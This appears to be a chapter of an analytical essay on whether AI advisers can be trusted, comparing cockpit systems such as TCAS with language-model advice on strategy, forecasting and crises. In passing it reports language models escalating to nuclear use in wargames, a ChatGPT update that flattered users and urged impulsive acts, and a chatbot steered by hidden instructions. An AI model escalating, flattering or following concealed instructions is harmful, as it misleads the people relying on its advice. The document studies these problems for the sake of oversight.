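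## Advice in the cockpit: systems that recommend but do not steer

The flight director bars that may have encouraged the pilot of Air France 447 to keep climbing were only advice. Other cockpit systems also choose an action to recommend and leave the pilot to carry it out. Such systems are a closer comparison for an AI adviser than the autopilot is.

A pilot with an advisory system never gives up control, so nobody has to hand it back. But the pilot can follow bad advice or ignore good advice, and may stop looking for problems that the system has not pointed out.

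### How TCAS chooses an order

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns a crew about an aircraft on a collision course and, if the danger grows, orders a climb or a descent. It is a last resort when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart, so it works without help from the ground. By 2007 more than 25,000 aircraft carried it, according to *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), an article from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Although an order is officially called a "resolution advisory", pilots must normally obey it. They normally fly it by hand, but the autopilot can do so on some newer Airbus aircraft.

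TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the devices that identify them to air traffic control. From the replies it works out how far away each aircraft is, how high, and how fast both are changing. In its booklet on the system, the FAA gives the formula for the time left until two aircraft are closest:

time (seconds) = 3,600 × distance (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots)

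Two airliners that are 12 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots are 48 seconds from meeting. At normal cruising heights, the crew then hears "traffic, traffic", a warning to look for the other aircraft and get ready. The order comes at 35 seconds, when the airliners are 8.75 miles apart. TCAS also estimates when the two will be at the same height, and it normally gives an order only if both times are short enough. Nearer the ground it waits longer, to limit unnecessary alarms. In 2024 the FAA gave the range of thresholds for an order as 15 to 35 seconds. Below about 1,000 feet TCAS gives no orders.

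TCAS projects the other aircraft's path and compares the vertical separation that climbing and descending would each give. It selects the direction that gives more, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so.

The TCAS calculation allows five seconds for the pilot to respond and about three more for the aircraft to reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. That leaves 27 of the 35 seconds at the full rate, enough to move the aircraft about 700 feet, which exceeds the 600-foot target at cruising height. If the pilot takes 15 seconds to respond, the aircraft moves only about 460 feet.

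If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio. The first to detect the threat selects a direction and sends a message restricting the other to the opposite one. Occasionally both select the same direction at the same moment, and the unit with the higher identification number then reverses its selection.

Engineers tested TCAS before any crew relied on it. The FAA ran millions of computer simulations, and in 1982 Piedmont Airlines carried a prototype on passenger flights for about 900 hours with its display hidden from the pilots. Piedmont's crews first saw the display and acted on it in a second trial five years later. The tests also established that TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder and that it depends on the other aircraft reporting its height correctly. In its safety studies, the FAA predicted that TCAS would cause some near-collisions but cut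 the total by more than 90%. Engineers have since tested its successor in billions of hours of simulated flight, according to *ACAS X*, a page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels with a crew of two. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed almost at a right angle, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The table is based on *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German air accident investigation agency.

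| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down |
| 34 | The Boeing's pilot switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
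| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The Tupolev's crew heard the order and discussed it. A copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was "guiding us down", and the crew kept descending.

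Either plan would probably have worked if both aircraft had kept to it. The Tupolev descended about 1,100 feet, which would have taken it safely below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If the Tupolev had climbed, the Boeing would have passed beneath it. TCAS had advised the Boeing to descend, which relied on the Tupolev climbing. Because the Tupolev descended instead, the Boeing's crew flew into its path by correctly following the advice.

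The controller did not know about the TCAS orders. Controllers usually learn of an order only when a pilot reports it, and the Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it. He was also working alone while a colleague rested, a night-time practice that his company had tolerated for years.

The BFU found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that regulators and equipment makers had interpreted them differently. The danger was already known. Law (2002), in *ACAS Bulletin 1*, described an earlier case in which a controller's instruction was the opposite of a TCAS order, and urged all crews to follow TCAS orders. Law, who managed the collision-avoidance programme at EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, was still preparing the bulletin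 when the aircraft collided.

In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation standards, changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a TCAS order even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The main exception is when obeying would endanger the aircraft. Under the FAA's guidance, a crew may also decline to follow an order if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it, but any crew that does not respond becomes responsible for avoiding a collision. Once a pilot has reported an order, the controller must not contradict it.

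Engineers also changed the software. TCAS could already reverse an order in mid-encounter, but did so poorly when one crew disobeyed and both aircraft were descending. A later version detects this situation.

Crews must follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, because pilots with half a minute left cannot work out which is right. This rule is defensible mainly because extensive testing has shown that TCAS prevents far more collisions than it causes, and because the crew of the other aircraft may be relying on it.

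### How often pilots comply

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) checked how crews responded, using a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace that covered more than nine million flight hours. The table compares the crews' responses eight seconds after the first order, which allows five seconds for the pilot to react and a realistic time for the aircraft to change its rate of climb.

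| Response | Orders to climb or descend (270) | Orders to level off (759) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 31% | 63% |
| Right direction but too weak | 39% | 28% |
| None | 23% | 4% |
| Opposite direction | 3% | Under 1% |
| Excessive | 3% | 5% |

Overall, 55% of the responses were correct. The first edition of the study used a stricter method and got a worse result. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) summarised that result as 38% of orders followed and 34% flown in the opposite direction. The stricter method made no allowance for reaction time, and many of the "opposite" cases were aircraft that had been climbing or descending fast when the order came and had not yet levelled off.

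Even the more generous figures show poor compliance for a compulsory order. Level-off orders often come when two aircraft are already about to stop at different assigned heights, so pilots may reasonably think they are in no danger. That explanation is less convincing for orders to climb or descend, which had worse compliance. The study did not examine pilots' reasons, and radar cannot show whether a crew had the other aircraft in sight. Lack of practice may also matter, since an aircraft received an order about once in 6,600 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 650 hours a year would receive one about every ten years.

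Responding correctly seems to help. In the closest encounters that involved an order to climb or descend, aircraft passed an average of about 460 feet apart vertically when the pilot complied and about 280 feet apart when the pilot did nothing. These averages come from only seven and 26 cases, respectively.

Pilots did better in an experiment reported in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013). On average they complied for 96.6% of an order's duration, but they complied fully in only 68% of runs. Training improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

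One problem with TCAS is therefore that pilots ignore good advice, something people seldom worry about with AI advisers. A TCAS order interrupts what the pilot is doing and may contradict a controller. People may be much less resistant to advice that saves them work and arrives while they are still deciding.

### A poor suggestion from a route planner

Layton, Smith and McCoy tested this kind of advice in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994). They gave each of 30 airline pilots one of three versions of a computer tool for rerouting a flight around bad weather.

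- With the simplest version, the pilot sketched a route on a map and the computer filled in details such as fuel and time.
- In another version, the pilot could also set limits, such as how much turbulence to accept, and ask the computer for a route that met them.
- The most automated version suggested a route at the outset, using limits already in the program.

The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it could propose a route that an experienced pilot would consider too close to a storm. When the suggestion was poor, pilots who saw it at the start were more likely to choose it than pilots who had only the sketching tool, even though both groups had the same weather information and could have drawn a better route.

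The same researchers compared the three designs again in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997), which added 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights. They concluded that a suggestion made early in a person's evaluation can influence how that person sees the situation and compares the alternatives. Someone who starts from a proposed route may look for reasons it would work and give less attention to the weather elsewhere.

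This suggests asking people for their own plan before showing them the computer's. A pilot who has already studied the storm has something to compare the suggestion with. Delaying a good suggestion presumably makes it less helpful, and delay is impractical when an order has to come within seconds. But a minister with a week to decide on sanctions could easily write down a preliminary view before opening the AI's paper.

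### Two kinds of automation bias

Automation bias means following automated advice instead of checking it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, with several colleagues, divided the mistakes it causes into two kinds. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice when other evidence contradicts it. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested whether 25 airline pilots in a simulator would miss automation failures and act on a false alert. The automation failed without warning in several ways, for example by not loading a new altitude correctly. The instruments showed each failure, but the pilots missed about 55% of them. Later, a false message reported an engine fire while the other engine indications stayed normal. Every pilot who received the message eventually shut the engine down,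 and about two-thirds remembered at least one other sign of fire, although there had been none.

Shutting down an engine that might be on fire is a defensible precaution, since ignoring a real fire would be much worse. But the pilots told the researchers separately that the message alone would not be enough to establish a fire. The false memories are more troubling, because they mean a person can sincerely report having checked the advice against evidence that did not exist.

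That experiment had no group flying without automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) included one in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, using 80 students and a set of simple flight-like tasks. All the students had gauges that were always right. Some also had an automated aid that was usually right, and the researchers told these students it was not perfect. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

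The students were novices with little reason to care about mistakes in a laboratory task. Even so, the omission result is strong evidence that an aid can make people worse at noticing what it misses, because both groups had the same accurate gauges. In later experiments, including one with professional pilots, adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error. Pilots in the 1998 study who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer mistakes, but telling pilots they would be held accountable did not have the same effect.

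A leader can guard against commission errors by checking the adviser's claims. Omission errors are harder to guard against because the advice doesn't show what it leaves out, so somebody has to study the situation without starting from the AI's paper. The aids in the cockpit experiments gave short, fixed messages, so experiments on how people rely on chatbots are a more direct test of how a leader would treat an AI's argument.

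### Language models in the cockpit

*A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) compared two AI assistants in a flight simulator with 23 volunteer pilots, most of them private pilots. Eleven had Claude 3 Opus, a general-purpose language model from 2024, which they could question by voice or text. The researchers gave it access to aircraft manuals and other aviation material. The other 12 pilots had LISA, which the researchers built themselves. It compared the aircraft's state with reports of past accidents and gave short warnings without being asked.

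Each pilot flew a heavily loaded light aircraft out of Telluride, a high mountain airport in Colorado, on a very hot day. In the first scenario, the engine was not producing full power, and the only sign was a gauge that read about 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. Pilots passed only if they abandoned the takeoff. In the second, the engine worked normally, and pilots had to choose the safer runway, set the flaps correctly and climb over the mountains. They had two attempts.

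| Outcome | General model | LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned the takeoff with the weak engine | 0 of 11 | 80% |
| Cleared the mountains with the sound engine | 4 of 11 | 100% |

By the second scenario, nine of the 11 pilots with the general model had stopped using it. The other two asked it about the flaps. The model recommended setting them slightly down, which is usual in training aircraft but wrong for this one in those conditions. Both pilots followed the advice and crashed. The model had access to the aircraft's 419-page handbook, which contained the right answer. According to Arnold and colleagues, most pilots already held the same mistaken belief about the flaps, so the model's answer removed a doubt that might have saved them.

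The paper's abstract attributes the two crashes directly to the model, but its results describe the bad advice as contributing to them. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because five of the nine pilots who did not consult the model also crashed. If the advice had made no difference, there would still have been a 38% chance (7/11 × 6/10) that both pilots who consulted the model would be among the seven who crashed. The case against the model therefore depends on the wrong flap setting, which is known to reduce the aircraft's performance, rather than on the number of crashes.

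The weak engine looks like a case of omission, because the gauge showed the problem and the assistant did not mention it. But no group flew without an assistant, so the study cannot show whether having one made pilots less watchful. The comparison was also uneven, because LISA received live data from the simulator, while the general model had only a description of the aircraft and the airports and responded only when asked. LISA's designers built it from accident reports and tested it on recreated accidents, in two scenarios at one airport. The paper does not give the size of the LISA group.

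Much stronger models have since replaced Claude 3 Opus, and a current one might well answer the flap question correctly. It still would not be equivalent to TCAS, whose designers know which situations it covers and how often it fails in them. Claude 3 Opus, a general-purpose model, would answer almost any question, and its wrong answer about the flaps agreed with what the pilots already believed. The pilots could at least have looked up the correct setting in the handbook.

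## Whether strategic AI advice has an operating envelope

Political leaders and armed forces already use general-purpose models like the one that gave two pilots the wrong flap setting. In an October letter to Donald Trump, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) collected three press reports of such use.

In the first, according to the coverage they cite, including an interview by Cortellessa in *What Trump Has Built* (2026), Trump himself spent hours talking to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, at a meeting with Musk in December 2025. He reportedly asked how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of President Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would likely celebrate. A few weeks later, Trump ordered the operation that captured Maduro. According to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), there is no evidence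 that the chatbot determined that decision.

In the second case, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Forces were preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The third case is a strike on an Iranian school that killed at least 123 children. Bloomberg attributed the strike partly to overreliance on AI, but this case seems to be about choosing targets, which is quite different from advising on strategy.

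Trump's political opponents wrote the letter and relied on journalists' sources, so these accounts are evidence that such use happens, but not of how often it happens or how much it matters. The Venezuelan case also shows how an adviser can gain a reputation. Trump reportedly concluded that Grok was "ingenious" after exiled Venezuelans in the United States celebrated. But "many" and "likely" would have fitted almost any outcome, Trump had not asked about exiles, and one good answer is very weak evidence that the next will be good.

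An operating envelope would give a leader a better basis for deciding whether to rely on the advice. It needs a stated domain, a measured record of reliability there, and a way to tell when a question falls outside it. Automatic landing has all three for crosswind: a limit in the flight manual, a demonstration that the system works up to that limit, and a wind report from the control tower.

### The part that can be scored

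Strategic advice is full of forecasts, and forecasts can be scored. A common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Scores are averaged over many questions, and lower is better. In October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the language model GPT-4.5 averaged 0.101. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, averaged 0.081.

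That gap has since narrowed a great deal. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. It uses a different score, in which zero means that the two teams did equally well and a negative number means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these figures for the bot team:

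| Round | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. This does not prove that the teams are equally good, because results vary a lot from question to question and the professionals answer only some of the questions (99 out of 297 in the spring round). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The choice of bots for the team also matters, since all 274 together scored −12.08.

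A second comparison supports the same conclusion. AI models have probably matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's own benchmark, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Critics have objected that on some of its questions, forecasters see the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, so they can do well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 forecasters and found none that had demonstrably beaten the price. But the median superforecaster had not beaten it either, so this result shows a weakness in the test rather than evidence against AI in particular.

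Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that an AI anchored to market prices will follow the market even when the market overreacts to news. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, and it concedes that it has made few comparisons of its own with language models. Still, the objection matters for strategy, because no public market prices how a rival cabinet would react to sanctions that a ministry is drafting in secret.

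Even with these reservations, forecasting comes close to having an envelope. The questions in the spring round concerned events that would be settled between January and May 2026. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives as typical examples how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date. On questions like these, about public events with a clear answer within a few months, the best bots forecast about as well as professionals. A minister's staff can check whether a question is of this kind before relying on the answer. They would also have to use the same system, because some of the bots competing on Metaculus combine a language model with a news search service, and the combination's score may not hold for the same model in an ordinary chat window.

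### From forecast to recommendation

Suppose a government is deciding whether to impose sanctions on a neighbour that has moved troops to a disputed border. An adviser might forecast a 30% chance that the troops will leave by March. The government can score that forecast in March. A recommendation needs at least two forecasts, one for what happens with sanctions and one for what happens without them, and the government will see only one of these futures. If it imposes sanctions and the troops leave, nobody can observe whether they would have left anyway. An adviser could be well calibrated on every forecast that gets scored and still be wrong about the difference between the options, which is what the government needs to know.

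Historians and economists can sometimes estimate what would have happened by comparing similar cases. But governments impose sanctions in some crises and not others for reasons that also affect the outcome, and the estimates can remain in dispute for decades.

The neighbour is also trying to work out what the government will do. Unlike the weather, which does not change in response to a forecast, a rival that knows which model a ministry consults can put the same question to that model and plan around the answer. A model with a good record against opponents who did not do this may do worse once they start.

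Ministers may also disagree about what the sanctions are for. One may put getting the troops out above almost everything else, while another cares more about exporters or about keeping an ally's support. They could agree on every forecast and still want different advice. No outcome can show which priority is right, so if an adviser chooses for them, perhaps just by treating a quick withdrawal as the goal, we can't judge that choice by measuring the adviser's accuracy.

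### How many crises a test would need

Suppose that people could agree on what counts as a failure. They would still need enough cases, for the same reason that a flight test of the one-in-a-billion target would take three billion hours. If the cases are independent, the number of failure-free cases, n, needed for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 ÷ p

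Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The table applies it to a state that faces two major crises a year, which would be a lot for most countries.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free cases needed | Time at two crises a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | About 15 years |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | About 150 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 1,500 years |

A single failure would raise the last requirement from about 3,000 cases to about 4,700. One failure in 1,000 is also a far laxer standard than the one in a billion that aviation regulators set for catastrophic failures.

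Pooling the experience of all states provides only limited evidence. The International Crisis Behavior project, an academic database, lists roughly 500 international crises since the end of the First World War. Handling every one of them without a failure would show only that an adviser's failure rate was below about 0.6%. Nobody can run this test properly on a language model, because its training data includes how the crises ended.

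Real cases would not be independent either. If twenty governments consult the same model, they share its blind spots, like redundant flight computers that share a power supply. Twenty good outcomes would be weaker evidence than twenty independent tests. The model would also change long before the cases had accumulated, so most of the record would come from versions no longer in use.

No human adviser has a certified failure rate, so it may seem unfair to demand one of an AI. A more reasonable test is whether the AI does better than the people it would replace, but that also requires more crises than there are. Suppose human advisers are wrong 30% of the time and the AI 20% of the time, a large improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 290 decisions from each. Metaculus gets through that many questions in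 a single round, so researchers can draw some conclusions about AI forecasters, but a foreign ministry would need more than a century to accumulate that many crisis decisions.

Aircraft engineers avoid such long tests by calculating a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. A language model judging a rival's intentions has no list of parts with known failure rates, so for now simulation is the only option left.

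### What wargames have found

A model can play thousands of simulated crises in the time a government takes to handle one. The most detailed recent study is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

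On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described only in words, with no numbers to show their severity. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had made the move learned of the change.

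Nine of the games had no stated deadline and 12 did. Games between copies of the same model are included in the table's last column but not in the wins.

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | In 86% of games |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | In 79% of games |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | In 64% of games |

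At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's accidents made its already extreme choices worse. No model picked any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender.

These alarming numbers don't measure how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. The models played leaders rather than advising them. The scenarios gave one side a risk-tolerant ruler, and in some the player was told that the opportunity might not come again, which is close to an instruction to press on. Payne also had no human players for comparison. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues did, in a US–China scenario, and by Payne's account it found language models significantly more aggressive than national security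 experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Rivera and colleagues also found that several models tended to escalate in simpler conflicts. So there is some support for the finding that models tend to escalate, though Payne's rates mean little outside the game.

GPT-5.2's results matter more for the question of an envelope. It used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of games without a deadline, but in every game with one. Without a deadline, it was so restrained that its opponents learned to take advantage of it. Anyone who had tested it only in those games would have concluded that it was cautious, perhaps too cautious, and would have badly misjudged how it behaves under a deadline.

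The sample is small. If deadlines had no effect on the model's results, there would still be about a 3% chance that all four of its open-ended games were among its six losses. Payne also points out that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could have caused part of the change. But the change in the model's use of nuclear weapons is hard to attribute to luck, and most real crises have a deadline.

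The games also show that an excellent forecasting record early in a crisis can come from an opponent that has not yet had a reason to act differently. In open-ended games, the models predicted each other fairly well. In one game with a deadline, Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had done exactly what it announced for five turns running and predicted another conventional operation, but GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons. In another, Gemini remarked that its opponent's false alarms might be hiding a real strike, but predicted that the opponent would stop at a threat. Gemini lost the game to a nuclear attack on that turn.

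Payne thinks simulation could become a powerful tool for studying crises, provided researchers first calibrate it against how people really reason. The need for calibration makes it difficult to use simulation to certify an adviser. Engineers can trust a flight simulator because they can compare it with a real aircraft in the same conditions, but there are almost no real nuclear crises to compare with a simulated one. Three thousand runs without a failure would therefore establish only that the adviser is reliable in the simulator.

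### Gans's model of AI as a strategist

Companies make more decisions than foreign ministries and usually find out sooner how they went, so business strategy ought to be an easier case. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) analyses it mathematically, starting from the economist Eric van den Steen's definition of a strategy as the smallest set of choices that best guides all the others. For example, a company's decision to sell luxury goods gives its factory, advertisers and recruiters most of the guidance they need.

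In the model, a project consists of several decisions, each made by a different manager. A decision earns money in two ways. It earns an amount α if it is the right choice on its own, and an amount γ for each other decision that it fits:

revenue from a decision = α (if right on its own) + γ (for each decision it fits)

Nobody knows the right choices in advance, and reasonable people with the same information can disagree about them. A strategist, human or AI, investigates some of the decisions and announces what they will be, so that managers can fit the rest around them.

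An invented company must decide how to position its product and how to make it. Each decision is worth 4 million if it is right on its own, and a good fit between them adds 10 million. If both managers make the choice that is right in isolation but the two clash, the company earns 8 million. If a strategist announces the right position and the factory adapts to it with a method that would be wrong on its own, the company earns 14 million. If the announced position is also wrong but the factory still fits it, the company earns 10 million, which is more than it earns from two correct decisions that clash.

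Gans separates the value of better decisions from the value of better coordination. This makes it harder to judge an AI strategist by results, because a firm that does well with an AI's plan may have benefited mainly from everyone following the same plan. Its success would then be weak evidence that the plan was right.

The model's most interesting result is that the more managers trust a strategist's judgement, the less formal control the strategist needs over them. In areas with plenty of data, where Gans takes AI to be strongest, people may come to agree with it of their own accord, so it needs the least authority there. Formal control would add the most where data are thin and people disagree, but that is also where the case for giving it to an AI is weakest. Gans recommends giving an AI different degrees of authority for different kinds of decision and extending them as it proves reliable.

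This resembles an operating envelope, and it is sensible advice for a company that can tell the two kinds of decision apart. But Gans assumes, rather than shows, that the AI is strong in data-rich areas, and calls the paper a thought experiment about systems well beyond those of early 2025. Also, in van den Steen's theory, strategy is most valuable when decisions are uncertain and irreversible. Those decisions often have the fewest precedents, so an AI strategist confined to areas with good data would be excluded from many of the decisions where strategy matters most.

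### Finding the edge

Even when an adviser has a good record in some area, its users need to be able to tell when they have left that area. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) describes the best-known experiment on this, which is now old. The researchers gave tasks to 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, such as developing ideas for a new product, consultants with AI finished about 12% more of the work, were 25% faster and produced better results. Another task, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, was to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands to back, using interview notes and sales figures. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get this task right than those without it.

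The "jagged frontier" of the title is the boundary between the tasks a model can do and those it cannot. It does not match the boundary between what people find easy and hard. The product task and the brand task would both have looked like ordinary consulting work.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well handle the brand question. Newer evidence suggests that the frontier moves quickly and is still jagged. Professional forecasters were far ahead of the bots in the second quarter of 2025 but barely ahead the following spring, so people who relied on the 2025 results would have been too cautious within a year. In Payne's games, the frontier fell between two versions of much the same crisis, one with a deadline and one without.

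In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list handback at the boundary of a system's competence as one way human oversight can work. Many of these boundaries are known for an autopilot, but an AI adviser's may lie where neither the developer nor the user has thought to look, and its answers can be equally fluent on either side. Gaube and colleagues also warn of model drift, in which a model's performance degrades over time. In international politics, this could happen without any change to the model, because a new government came to power in the rival state.

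### Attempts to write an envelope for AI

Aviation regulators have had to consider what an operating envelope for machine learning would look like. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), now in its second issue (2024), uses the term *operational design domain* for the set of conditions in which a machine-learning component is designed to work. For a camera system that recognises runways, the domain might include the range of light levels, the visibility, the angle of approach and the types of runway. The manufacturer has to define the domain, collect data that cover it and show how well the component performs there. The system should also monitor whether its inputs are still inside the domain and alert the user if they are not. These requirements closely match the three tests.

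An operating envelope works for the camera because engineers can say which conditions matter and then film runways in all of them. One could try the same with international crises by recording whether each side has nuclear weapons, whether there is a deadline, whether either leader faces an election and so on. But ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 combinations, about twice the number of crises in the historical database. Most combinations would have no examples, and the ten features might not be the right ones. Before 2026, few people would have expected a deadline to be one of the main conditions under which a cautious model turns to nuclear weapons.

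EASA's guidance also assumes that the model is frozen when the regulator approves it. Companies often update commercial chatbots, so a ministry that wanted its operating envelope to stay valid would have to keep using one version and retest before switching to another. It would then be using an older model than its rivals, which many governments would find hard to accept.

A more practical option for armed forces is to restrict what each system is used for. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a 2025 report by Probasco, Toner and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), called for decision-support systems to have clear operational scopes and for their users to be properly trained. A tool that predicts how much fuel a brigade will need next week can have a clear scope because the quantity is well defined, the army finds out within days whether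 the prediction was right, and it can collect hundreds of cases in a year. A tool that recommends whether the brigade should cross a border cannot meet the same conditions.

A written scope can still be useful even though it does not stop anyone from typing a different question into a chatbot. The crosswind limit for automatic landing also depends on the crew to respect it. A ministry could set similar rules, such as allowing AI forecasts on dated questions with public answers, scoring those forecasts, and requiring officials to confirm from another source any factual claim that could start a military operation. The officer who wrote about the Chinese ship would then have had to check the cargo. Trump's question about Venezuela could have been put as a forecast, with a date, a place and a measure of what would count as celebrating. But no one knows how to test a scope that includes the question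 of whether to capture Maduro.

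## Whether users can tell when an AI adviser is wrong

Even if a ministry consults its AI adviser only on questions where the adviser has a good record, it still has to judge each answer. A pilot can check the mode display to see what the autopilot is doing. Several features of an AI adviser might help the ministry in a similar way.

| Possible signal | What it could tell the user | Main weakness |
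|---|---|---|
| Notice of the model version, instructions and tools | Which system is answering | Does not show how its answers will differ |
| Stated confidence | How likely the answer is to be right | May not match how often the system is right |
| Abstention (declining to answer) | That the question is beyond the system | The system may answer anyway, or refuse for another reason |
| Cited evidence | What supports the answer | Does not show what the system left out |
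| Visible reasoning | How the system reached the answer | May omit steps that mattered |

The notice of version, instructions and tools is the closest to an autopilot's mode display, because it reports settings that somebody chose. The other signals would have to do more, because an adviser in effect recommends the altitude, and no autopilot estimates whether the altitude its crew picked is sensible.

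### Silent updates and hidden instructions

In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users extravagantly and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI had tested the update, but the problem emerged only from users' reports after release, according to Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*. (Goodfire sells tools for inspecting the inside of models, so it has an interest in the view that ordinary testing is not enough.)

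For users, this was much like an uncommanded mode change, because the same question in the same window got a different kind of answer. Pilots often miss mode changes that their display shows correctly, and users are even less likely to notice an unannounced update.

Companies that build products on a language model usually add instructions that users don't see. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used such instructions to make a chatbot argue for the right answer to some puzzles and a wrong answer to others. The chatbot looked the same to participants each time.

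Changing an AI adviser's model version or hidden instructions is only partly like changing an autopilot's mode, though. Engineers define each autopilot mode in advance, and a pilot can look up what it does and select another. A minister notified of a new model version would not learn which answers had changed, and in April 2025 OpenAI evidently did not know this either. There is also no fixed list of hidden instructions, since an instruction can be anything that someone can put into words. Somebody may also want to keep it hidden, as Boeing did when it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A notice would still be useful, because the ministry would then know that the adviser's earlier record may no longer apply.

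### What 90% confidence should mean

An adviser is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of 100 claims that it gives 90% confidence, about 90 should be true. Chance alone could easily make that 86 or 94, but not 70. If only 70 are true, the adviser is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and users should read its "90%" as 70%. The Brier score, the measure used earlier for forecasts, shows how costly this is:

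Brier score = 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25

An adviser that gave every claim a 50% chance of being true would get the same score. Overconfidence also compounds. If a recommendation depends on five independent claims, all five hold 59% of the time when each has a 90% chance of being true, but only 17% of the time when each has a 70% chance.

An AI adviser's confidence helps users spot wrong answers only if it is higher when the adviser is right than when it is wrong. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. An adviser that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to doubt.

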